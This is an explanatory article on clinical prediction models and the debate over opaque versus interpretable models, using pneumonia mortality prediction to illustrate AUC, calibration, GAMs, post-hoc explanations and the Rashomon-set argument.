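# Interpretability and discrimination in clinical machine learning: opaque models, variable-importance rankings and generalized additive models

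## Clinical risk models and how their accuracy is measured

A clinical risk model estimates the probability of an outcome from facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that the patient already has a disease, while a prognostic model estimates the probability of a future event, such as death or readmission to hospital. Doctors use these probabilities to decide, for example, whether to operate or wait, or whether to admit a patient or send them home.

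This section uses pneumonia as its example. In the United Kingdom, pneumonia caught outside hospital kills about 29,000 people a year, and 5% to 20% of patients admitted with it die, according to a 2025 systematic review, *The use of machine learning based models to predict the severity of community acquired pneumonia in hospitalised patients*. Patients at high risk of death should be treated in hospital, but those at low risk usually do better at home, where treatment is cheaper and more comfortable. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) notes that home treatment is also safer, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

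Studies in this literature repeatedly use a set of records on 14,199 adults with pneumonia whose stays at 78 American hospitals ended in 1987 or 1988. The records include 46 findings for each patient, and 1,542 patients (10.86%) died. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used them to compare eight kinds of model, as part of a 1990s project on whom to treat at home. The records are imperfect for that purpose because every patient had already been admitted, and the findings are the most abnormal ones from the first 48 hours, so they include information a doctor would not have when deciding whether to admit someone.

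### What a person can read in each kind of model

Logistic regression is the standard method. It gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a probability *p*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

Suppose a hypothetical model has a starting value $b_0$ of −3.5, to which confusion adds 0.7 and fast breathing adds 0.9. A patient with neither sign has a risk of about 3%. A patient with both has a sum of −1.9 and a risk of about 13%. A reader can follow every step, see that confusion doubles the odds of death for every patient, and object to that. The model becomes harder to read as terms are added. The logistic regression that Cooper and colleagues tested had 20 predictors and nine interactions, and when two predictors interact, no single weight gives the effect of either.

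Point scores are cruder and easier to use. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, recommends one called CURB65 for adults in hospital. It gives one point each for confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol per litre, 30 or more breaths a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. A score of 0 or 1 means a risk of death below 3%, and doctors should consider sending the patient home. A score of 2 means a risk of 3% to 15%. A score of 3 or more means a risk above 15%, and doctors should consider admitting the patient. Anyone can read the whole score and see what it ignores, such as the difference between a patient of 66 and one of 96, who get the same point for age.

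The Pneumonia Severity Index is more detailed. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, derived it from 14,199 inpatients and checked it on another 38,039. In the MSD Manual's version, *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)*, low blood sodium adds 20 points, fluid around the lung adds 10, and a total above 90 means admission. Zhu, Bak and Gao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia*, report that these two scores are still the most common tools for predicting pneumonia outcomes. They criticize such scores for missing interactions between findings and describing the patient at only one moment.

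A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight of a logistic regression with a curve. For example, the risk from age can stay flat until 50 and then rise. A person reads the model by looking at the curves one at a time.

A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, and anybody can trace a patient's path through a small one. A random forest averages the predictions of several hundred trees, each grown on a different random sample of the patients. A person can still read any one of the trees, but can't hold hundreds in mind at once to understand the averaged prediction.

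Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but builds them in sequence. Each small tree corrects the errors of those before it, and the prediction comes from their sum. A tree from the middle of the sequence therefore means little on its own. A person can more easily examine the model's output, for example by changing a patient's urea and running the model again to see how the predicted risk changes.

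Deep networks pass the predictors through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it. Anyone with the model file can read the weights, often millions of them, but only those in the first layer apply directly to individual predictors such as urea or age.

The newest family is the tabular foundation model, a network that its developers have pretrained on a great many data tables. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) describes one pretrained on millions of simulated tables. A hospital supplies data on its past patients as a kind of prompt, and the network returns a risk for a new patient without any fitting, so there are not even hospital-specific weights to inspect.

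### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines the AUC equivalently as the share of such pairs that the model ranks correctly, which makes it possible to calculate by hand.

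| Patient | Outcome | Predicted risk | Prediction halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | died | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| B | survived | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | died | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| D | survived | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| E | survived | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Pairing each of the two patients who died with each of the three survivors gives six pairs. Patient A has a higher predicted risk than all three survivors, so all three of A's pairs are correct. Patient C ranks above D and E but below B, so two of C's pairs are correct and one is wrong. Five of the six pairs are correct, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half a correct pair.

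AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the ROC curve, which plots the share of deaths that a model correctly flags against the share of survivors it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly.

The AUCs of good models often differ by 0.01 or 0.02. Cooper and colleagues tested their models on 4,352 patients. If the death rate in this group matched the overall rate, about 470 of them died, which gives about 1.8 million pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. A gain of 0.01 in AUC then means about 18,000 more pairs ranked correctly. But doctors make decisions about individual patients, and many of the reordered pairs may involve patients whom a doctor would have treated the same way under either model.

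AUC differs from accuracy, which is the share of patients for whom a model is right. A model that predicted survival for every pneumonia patient would be right 89% of the time and have an AUC of 0.5. AUC also depends on which patients the model is tested on. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites a model for in vitro fertilisation whose reported AUC was too high because the test sample included many obvious cases. Adding a hundred healthy 20-year-olds to the five patients above would have the same effect. Two AUCs can therefore be safely compared only when both come from the same patients.

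A model must also be tested on patients whose records were not used to develop it. Internal validation uses patients from the same population as the development data, as Cooper and colleagues did when they held back 30% of their records. External validation is a harder test that uses patients from another place, period or setting. Van Calster and colleagues insist that even then there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful.

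Some studies record when patients die as well as whether they do. *Beyond AUC*, a 2026 review for cancer doctors, describes the concordance index, or C-index, as the equivalent of the AUC for such survival data. In its common form, the C-index is the share of usable pairs of patients in which the one who died sooner had the higher predicted risk. A patient who died on day 5 and one who died on day 20 form a usable pair. A patient who left the study alive on day 3 cannot be compared with either, because nobody knows who lived longer.

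### Calibration

The last column of the table shows every predicted probability halved. The order of the patients stays the same, so five of the six pairs are still correct and the AUC is still 0.83.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual risk, so about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should have the outcome. If the original model is well calibrated, about 200 of 1,000 patients given a 20% risk of death will die. The halved model gives the same patients a 10% risk, but about 200 of them still die. A hospital that used the halved model and admitted everyone with a predicted risk of 15% or more would send all 1,000 home.

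Conversely, a model that assigned all 14,199 pneumonia patients a risk of 10.86%, the overall death rate, would be perfectly calibrated. But its AUC would be 0.5, because every pair of patients would be tied.

Van Calster and colleagues examined ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, in 894 women. Its AUC was 0.91, but 23% more women had malignant tumours than the model predicted. The team then recalibrated the model with a small second regression that shifts and rescales its predictions, which brought the predicted risks closer to the observed rates. Recalibration could not change the AUC because it kept the patients in the same order of risk.

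A hospital can correct poor calibration with its own data if it has enough. In simulations by Ebrahim, recalibrating on 500 local patients was often harmless or helpful, but recalibrating on only 100 made models built on 500 patients worse. Poor ranking, however, needs a better model or better data. This difference is probably one reason why the argument over opaque models concentrates on discrimination. Another reason is poor reporting. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, 2025) notes that 56 of 71 studies in a 2019 review that compared machine learning with logistic regression did not report calibration.

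An opaque model can be as well calibrated as an interpretable one. Ebrahim's simulations set every patient's true risk in advance, so predictions could be checked against it directly. TabPFN-3.5, a tabular foundation model, came as close to the true risks as a penalized logistic regression in 44 of the 48 main scenarios and closer in the other four. However, the margins for "as close" were so wide that in 12 of the 48 scenarios even a perfect model would have been rated only as close as the regression.

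Statisticians use net benefit to assess whether a model leads to better decisions, because discrimination and calibration can't establish that. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives.

### Black boxes, readable models and explanations

A black box, or opaque model, is one that people cannot follow, either because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret (Rudin 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). A secret formula may be as simple as CURB65, and people can read it once its owner publishes it. The pneumonia records came from a company, MediQual, that collected them mainly to adjust hospitals' death rates for how ill their patients were, using a proprietary classification. Disclosure would remove that secrecy too. Most of the medical dispute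 is about complexity, which disclosure does not reduce. A boosted model with 2,000 trees is opaque even to a hospital that has the complete code.

One response to complexity is to build a glass-box model, whose structure shows how it makes each prediction. Another is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, a summary or approximation made after training. If a boosted model gives a patient a 30% risk of death, for example, a post-hoc method might break this down into 11 percentage points for the average patient, 8 for age, 7 for urea and 4 for breathing rate. This breakdown does not give the risk for another patient with a different urea level, because the boosted model calculates risk through its trees. A point score looks similar, but it is calculated by adding the points, so a reader who knows them can work out the next patient's total.

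Interpretability is also a matter of degree. Rudin describes a spectrum, from models in which a reader can see how all the variables act together to models with only a light constraint, such as a rule that predicted risk must never fall as a certain variable rises.

Authors use "interpretable" and related terms inconsistently. Rudin calls a model "interpretable" when people can understand it directly and reserves "explainable" for black boxes with a second model attached. Hu makes a similar distinction but rates logistic regression high on both. Caruana and colleagues prefer "intelligible". *Advancing ethical AI in healthcare through interpretability* (Ning, Liu and Liu, 2025) counts SHAP and LIME, two popular post-hoc methods, among the most common "interpretable AI" techniques, which is nearly the reverse of Rudin's usage. Rudin and colleagues rightly complain that this confusion obscures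 the arguments, since a reader who sees "interpretable model" in an abstract cannot tell whether it means a point score or a deep network with an explanatory chart. In what follows, "interpretable", "readable" and "glass-box" all describe a model whose own structure shows how it makes each prediction, and "post-hoc explanation" describes anything added to an opaque model afterwards.

The term "machine learning" is also used inconsistently. Zhu and colleagues list logistic regression as an example of machine learning, while Hu distinguishes regressions whose form researchers specify in advance from those that an algorithm tunes to the data.

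### Tables, images and signals

The kind of data matters as much as the kind of model. In tabular data, each row is a patient and each column has a meaning by itself, such as age, sodium level or history of stroke. In images, free text and signals such as heart tracings, a single pixel, word or voltage means almost nothing alone, so the model must learn the meaningful patterns.

A chest X-ray can enter a model as recorded findings or as raw pixels. Seven of the 46 findings in the pneumonia records, including fluid around the lung and a collapsed lobe, come from X-rays that someone had already read, and each is recorded as yes or no. CheXNeXt, a deep network that Zhu and colleagues describe, starts from the pixels instead. It learned from a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and detected disease with an AUC of 0.851, compared with 0.823 for radiologists.

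Hu considers machine learning clearly superior on images and text, but its added value on tabular clinical data is uncertain and depends on the data. No one proposes replacing a neural network that reads X-rays with a point score calculated from pixels, although Rudin and colleagues argue that image networks can be made partly interpretable without losing accuracy. Disagreement is sharpest over tabular data, where a logistic regression, a GAM and a boosted model can all use the same variables.

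In clinical risk prediction, gradient boosting and deep networks sometimes rank patients slightly better than any glass-box model, meaning one that a person can read. Some researchers would give up that gain and use only glass-box models. Others would accept an opaque model if it has passed proper tests, and a third group would accept one if it comes with a ranking of the variables that matter. They disagree about how large the gain is, how much it benefits patients, and how much people can learn about a model from such a ranking.

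## The case for using only models that can be read

The researchers in the 1990s pneumonia project hoped to test their models in a clinical trial where doctors would see a patient's predicted risk before deciding whether to admit them. According to Caruana and colleagues, neural networks ranked patients by risk most accurately. On one dataset the networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on the 14,199 records described earlier their AUC was higher by about 0.02. But the researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

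*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes a less accurate model, made of rules that anyone could read, which learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The team showed this rule to the project's doctors, who consider asthma a serious risk factor. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice trouble breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

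The rule was therefore true of patients who had received that treatment. But the project's aim was to decide whom to treat at home, and a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk might lead hospitals to send them home without the care that had kept such patients alive. Testing the model on held-out records would not have exposed the danger, because hospitals had treated the asthmatics in those records the same way, and the rule would even have improved the AUC.

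The researchers ruled out the networks because they could not tell what needed repair besides the asthma rule. That rule alone would not have been enough reason. They assumed the networks had learned it, but they knew of several repairs, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example of another problem. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

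Later work suggests they were right to worry. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM with interactions to the pneumonia records, and its curves showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease. These patients, too, may have received earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana believes the old network had learned the same patterns without anyone knowing.

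The best reply is that the fault lies in the data. Caruana agrees, and the rules, the logistic regression and the GAM all learned the asthma pattern, although people could read all three. For some purposes the pattern is not a fault, since an insurer predicting its costs needs the death rate of asthmatics as hospitals actually treat them. A readable model gives people a chance to notice such a pattern, but somebody with medical knowledge still has to look. The 1990s team had readable models and apparently missed the patterns for chest pain and lung disease. A readable model also does not supply the cause of a pattern. In the pneumonia project, the doctors supplied the explanation about intensive care. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) argues more generally that a model only maps inputs to predictions, however transparent it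 is, and that causal understanding needs a separate framework.

Researchers can also probe an opaque model by changing "asthma" from no to yes in some patients' records and seeing whether the predicted risk falls. Doing this for all 46 findings is easy and would probably have exposed the patterns for asthma, chest pain and lung disease. Patterns that depend on two findings together are harder to expose, since 46 findings make 1,035 pairs. The asthma case is thus a strong argument against using an opaque model that nobody has probed, but a weaker one if researchers have probed it thoroughly.

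A second well-known example of a hidden fault is a network that detects pneumonia in X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained it on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two places but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%), so ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. This suggests the pneumonia network had partly learned to recognize hospitals. When the team trained it on data with equal pneumonia rates at both places, it did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the original two.

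Rudin reports that the network had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which refers to the X-ray machine rather than the lungs. Rudin argues that nobody could have missed this with an interpretable model, or even an explained one. But Zech and colleagues found the problem in an opaque network by testing it at another hospital and making heat maps of the parts of an image that identified the hospital. The example therefore supports external testing at least as much as it supports readable models.

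### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

In a 2019 essay in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin turned such worries into a general case against black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Several of her examples, especially COMPAS, come from criminal justice. COMPAS is a secret commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again.

Rudin first argues that accurate models can also be readable. On well-prepared tabular data, simple models often do as well as boosted trees and deep networks. Rudin's own team tried to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid from messy records, some of them from the 1890s. With the data held fixed, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about them, and correcting these improved the predictions considerably. Rudin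 also suspects that the literature exaggerates the advantage of complex models, because journals tend to reject papers that report small gains and researchers tune their own methods more carefully than the ones they compare them with.

This claim is about what often happens, and it has exceptions. One is the gap between AUCs of 0.86 and 0.77 in the pneumonia project. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a reply to Rudin, reports another, in which an opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM with smooth curves had 0.900. Only pooled comparisons of many studies can show how common such gaps are.

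Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, defends a more precise version of this claim. Her 2019 essay named logistic regression among the simple models that often match complex ones. She now considers linear models too simple for many problems, and knows of no healthcare model in which risk should rise in a straight line with age. Her simple models now include GAMs and carefully optimized decision trees that fit on a sheet of paper. The 0.77 in the pneumonia project came from logistic regression, so it doesn't contradict this version, but the 0.900 came from a GAM and counts against it.

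Readable models also take more work to build. Rudin accepts this, but argues that when the stakes are high, the extra analyst time is worth spending to avoid a flawed model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which discusses the same question in physics, concludes that the trade-off is really between interpretability and efficiency, because specialists have to build knowledge of the subject into a readable model to make it accurate. A large health service can probably hire such specialists, but a small hospital may have none.

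Rudin's best-known argument is against post-hoc explanations of opaque models. A hospital could replace the model with an explanation that matched it for every patient. Any other explanation is wrong for some patients, and a doctor can't tell which. Even an explanation that matches nearly every prediction may use different variables from the model. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the American data that Rudin has studied. An explanation could imitate its predictions by using race, and so indicate that the model flagged a defendant for being black when race was not among its inputs.

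The argument works against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but a statement about a model can be true and useful without reproducing it. "Predicted risk never falls as urea rises" could be exactly true of a boosted model with 2,000 trees, though it could not replace the model. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, add that scientists learn a great deal from idealized models they know to be false. An approximate explanation can likewise help a doctor foresee how a prediction would change if the patient's data changed.

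*Evaluating Explanation Methods* turns explanations into predictors to try to measure what is lost. The predictor built from SHAP values had an AUC of 0.895, close to the GAM's 0.900. The paper concludes that a hospital or company that uses a black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what the GAM would have shown. That seems to overrate the explanations, because two models can have similar AUCs while using different variables, as in Rudin's example about race. The result therefore doesn't show whether a doctor would have spotted the asthma rule.

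Rudin also complains that explanations leave out too much. The essay shows a photograph of a husky with two heat maps, one marking the pixels that mattered for the label "Siberian husky" and the other those that mattered for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same. They show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. But people shorten readable models too. Caruana and colleagues built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, and they show only the top six to explain its prediction for a patient. The advantage of their model is that a doctor who has doubts can look up the other terms, and all the terms together add up exactly to the patient's score.

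Another argument is that doctors and judges often know things that are not in the database. Suppose a pneumonia patient lives alone and can't be relied on to take tablets. A doctor who uses CURB65 can see that the score leaves this out and can admit the patient anyway. With an opaque score, it is harder to know how much to adjust. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. A published list of the inputs would let them know, even if the model were very complicated. Even with a readable score, doctors and judges must still use their judgement to decide how much to adjust, because the score's points come from data that don't include the missing fact.

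Finally, complicated models make data-entry errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If people enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. At the same rate, 37% of pneumonia records with 46 findings and 5% of CURB65 scores would contain at least one. This is a good reason to use few inputs, but a model with few inputs can still be opaque, and the readable readmission model uses 3,956. COMPAS is also an awkward example for the medical dispute because, as Rudin says, it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

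### Why a simple and accurate model often exists

Rudin offers a technical reason to expect that a readable model will do well. It relies on the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a Japanese film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

$$R(\theta) = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(\hat f) + \theta\}$$

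Here *F* is a family of models, *L* is a model's error on the training data, $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest error, and $\theta$ is the extra error allowed. If the best model is wrong for 10% of patients and $\theta$ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the family that is wrong for at most 11%.

Suppose that every complicated model in the family has a simple model near it, whose predictions differ from its own by no more than some small distance. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a complicated model and everything within that distance of it, then that model's simple neighbour is also in the set and is therefore almost as accurate as the best model. The more separate regions of this size the set contains, the more simple models it must include.

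Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, attribute the large size of the set of good models to noise, meaning that the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. Two pneumonia patients can have the same 46 findings, and one may die while the other lives. A very flexible model fits some of these chance outcomes and then does badly on new patients, so the analyst has to limit the model's complexity. A larger share of simpler models come close to the best. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) found this on 19 datasets, where the share of good models shrank as the decision trees or linear models became more complex.

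Rudin, Zhong and colleagues illustrate the effect with data on loan defaults from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO had run a contest to explain black-box models of these data, and its organizers thought that no interpretable model could be as accurate. The AUC was 0.789 for boosted trees, 0.792 for an eight-layer neural network, 0.801 for logistic regression and 0.806 for a readable two-layer model. These differences are smaller than the variation between test samples, so the four models are best treated as equally accurate.

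The argument makes a readable model likely but does not guarantee one. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the Rashomon set can be tiny, for example when a complicated rule determines the outcome without any noise. Rudin's 2025 essay puts image recognition in a different class for this reason, since a photograph that shows a chair always shows a chair. Even when a good simple model exists, people may fail to find it. Semenova and colleagues note that finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, although newer algorithms often find good small trees and GAMs within minutes.

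The choice of $\theta$ matters even more to the clinical dispute. A readable model in the Rashomon set is "almost as accurate" only by a standard that the analyst has chosen. If the analyst allows a loss of 0.02 in AUC, the readable model may be 0.02 worse, which is about the gap between the logistic regression and the neural network that the pneumonia researchers had to choose between. The argument doesn't show whether that loss matters to patients. It also doesn't show that the readable model is safe, since a model in the set may still rate asthmatics as low-risk.

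### From argument to policy

The stronger of Rudin's two proposals is to ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies would have to make sure that no such model existed before selling a black box, and selling one when such a model did exist might count as false advertising. To replace the lost profits, Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public. Rudin admits that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from work that benefits society.

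The weaker proposal would require any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin hopes this would make organizations try such methods, and do so properly for fear of criticism.

The ban would be hard to enforce. A regulator would have to decide whether AUCs of 0.86 and 0.85 are "equal", and a company that did not look hard for a readable model would not find one. The reporting rule is much more practical. A company could still put too little effort into the readable model, but outsiders with access to the data could show that a better one is possible. In the pneumonia project, the rule would have required reporting the readable model's AUC of 0.77 alongside the opaque model's 0.86, and hospitals could have judged whether the difference was worth the risk.

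Later statements mostly treat readable models as a default with exceptions. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues want them as the default for many high-stakes decisions, particularly where outcomes are noisy and interpretable models have done well on similar problems. They would allow a black box if it is 100% accurate, if nobody needs a reason for its output, or if there is no practical way to build an interpretable model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends logistic regression, rules and simple trees as the primary choice in high-stakes clinical settings where safety and regulation require transparency. It advises against these models when relationships are highly nonlinear or involve complex interactions. A GAM can handle many of the nonlinear cases, so the exception may be narrower than that.

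Bektaş and Gönen (2025) take a harder line in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*. But they concede that simple scores may be inaccurate on complex data, such as measurements of gene activity, and some of the alternatives they recommend are barely readable. One method sorts genes into biological pathways and learns a weight for each. The weights show which pathways the model relies on, but not how a patient's own measurements lead to the prediction, so they are closer to a variable-importance ranking than to a point score.

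### When a less accurate model might help patients more

The arguments so far are meant to show that readable models lose little or no accuracy. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue that a readable model can be the better choice even when it is less accurate. They are responding to the philosopher Alex John London, who called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for the risk to patients.

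Hatherley and colleagues argue chiefly that a prediction helps a patient only if somebody acts on it sensibly. People often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when following it would give better results overall. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and Hatherley and colleagues cite evidence that it is most common among experts and when the algorithm seems opaque. If doctors ignore an accurate black box, patients don't benefit from its accuracy, so designers would have a reason to build readable models even if doctors' preference for them were only a prejudice.

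Doctors could make better decisions with a slightly less accurate model if they followed its advice more often. Suppose that doctors make the right decision for 80% of patients on their own. An opaque model is right for 90%, but doctors follow it only half the time. A readable model is right for 88%, and doctors follow it 80% of the time. If they are no more likely to follow good advice than bad, they will make the right decision for 85% of patients with the opaque model and about 86% with the readable one.

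The result depends entirely on the invented numbers. If doctors followed both models equally often, the opaque one would lead to better outcomes. Hatherley and colleagues show that a less accurate model could lead to better outcomes, but they cite no trial in which one did. Training might reduce doctors' reluctance to follow opaque models, which would be better than giving up accuracy permanently. Patients may also have different priorities from doctors. In a study of citizens' juries that the paper cites, participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

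They accept that black boxes could bring substantial benefits to medicine and that the risks may eventually become small enough to justify using them, but they reject the assumption that the more accurate model must be better for patients. Choosing between models therefore requires evidence about how doctors behave with each kind, which only experiments with clinicians can provide.

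## The case for opaque models that have been tested

Alex John London argued in 2019 that if careful tests show a prediction model is more accurate than the alternatives, doctors should not reject it merely because nobody can explain it. He based this argument on treatments such as aspirin and lithium. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain.

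London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will carry its load because they know nearly all the causes involved. Doctors know far less about the causes that affect their patients, and medical theories have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group, and the trial was stopped early. A trial is therefore much stronger evidence that a treatment works than a plausible explanation is.

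Doctors' reasoning is often opaque too. A doctor deciding whether a trial's result applies to an 85-year-old with kidney disease relies on associations learned from experience that colleagues can't inspect. Researchers can at least measure a computer model's accuracy and improve it.

London also thinks that readable models can mislead people into treating associations as causes. One model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher risk of hospital readmission. That association is easy to read, but a hospital can't learn from it how to prevent readmissions. London takes a similar view of the asthma rule, and thinks the problem was its proposed use.

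London proposes treating models much as regulators treat drugs. Each model would have a stated use, as a drug has stated indications. Developers would test it on data from several places, then compare it with usual care in a prospective trial that measured outcomes patients care about. Hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards.

McCoy and colleagues connect this argument to evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing treatment on the best available research. They compare explaining a model to explaining a drug's mechanism, and conclude that explanations are valuable only as a means to other ends, such as better performance or trust. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* adds that a doctor can appraise the testing of an opaque model as they would a treatment trial. For example, a doctor with an elderly patient can check whether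 the training data included enough elderly people. The doctor can do this without following the model's calculations, as long as the developer has published who the data came from.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this reasoning a consistency argument because it applies the same standards of evidence to models as to other medical interventions. It is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban opaque models from medicine. It is less helpful for choosing between an opaque model and a readable one, as Hatherley and colleagues point out, because readable models may have advantages of their own. If two drugs worked equally well, a doctor could sensibly prefer the one with a known mechanism, since its interactions with other drugs would be easier to predict.

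### Trusting a model because it is reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what would justify a doctor in believing an opaque model. They first reject the idea that a post-hoc explanation can make the model transparent, because, as Rudin also argues, a doctor can't tell whether the explanation is right, and so has two models to worry about instead of one. This objection doesn't apply to CURB65, because a doctor who reads that score is reading the model itself.

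Their alternative is "computational reliabilism". A doctor is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Four kinds of evidence could show that it is reliable:

- Developers compare its answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They check whether its results depend on some artificial feature of the model.
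- The methods used to build and run it have a record of success or failure.
- Experts in cancer treatment judge its results.

These are sensible things to ask for, but "most of the time" is a loose standard for a program that sets chemotherapy doses. A program could choose the right dose for 95% of patients and still give some of the others a toxic dose. Durán and Jongsma don't say how much evidence of each kind is enough. They are also inconsistent about transparency. They say that their account does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque model is reliable.

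Durán and Jongsma conclude that even when a model is reliable, doctors and families must still weigh the options, which they can do without knowing how the model reached its estimate. Suppose a reliable model estimates that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous blood infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately because waiting could be fatal. Another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both doctors believe the model and are trying to be safe. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear opaque models.

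### Why some researchers prefer validation to explanations

Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) against requiring an explanation for each prediction an opaque model makes. Many people hope such explanations will add the reassurance of a readable model while keeping the opaque model's accuracy. The paper's objection is to post-hoc explanations, not to readable models in general, because a post-hoc explanation gives the doctor a plausible reason that may not be the real one. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", because doctors believe they understand the model better when they don't.

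They also expect practical problems. Changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation, and even experts may not be able to say why. After a mistake, an investigator who relies on the explanation is studying an approximation of the function that produced the decision. People also tend to fit explanations into stories they already believe.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a related argument about heat maps in 2021. Suppose a network reports pneumonia and the map highlights the lower right lung. The doctor still doesn't know whether the network responded to the shadow of an infection, the edge of the heart or some texture in the image. Most doctors would probably assume it was the shadow, because that is what they would look for themselves. The map may therefore make them trust the network more without good reason. Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations can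 help developers look for faults, but they would rely on thorough validation to decide whether a model is fit for use on patients.

Heat maps often fail to mark the right place. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports a study led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, which compared seven ways of making heat maps with radiologists on ten common findings in chest X-rays. All seven did worse than the radiologists. The result is slightly ambiguous, because a map that marks the wrong place may misrepresent the network, or may correctly show that the network relied on the wrong part of the image. A doctor looking at a single map can't tell which. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* notes that some clinics already use such maps for quality assurance.

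Explanations can also lead doctors to distrust a good model. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that people find it hard not to read an explanation causally. A doctor who sees that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk may conclude that the model is broken, even if the prediction is right for the decision at hand. The paper proposes basing trust on validation and on studies of whether a model improves the decisions that doctors and patients make together.

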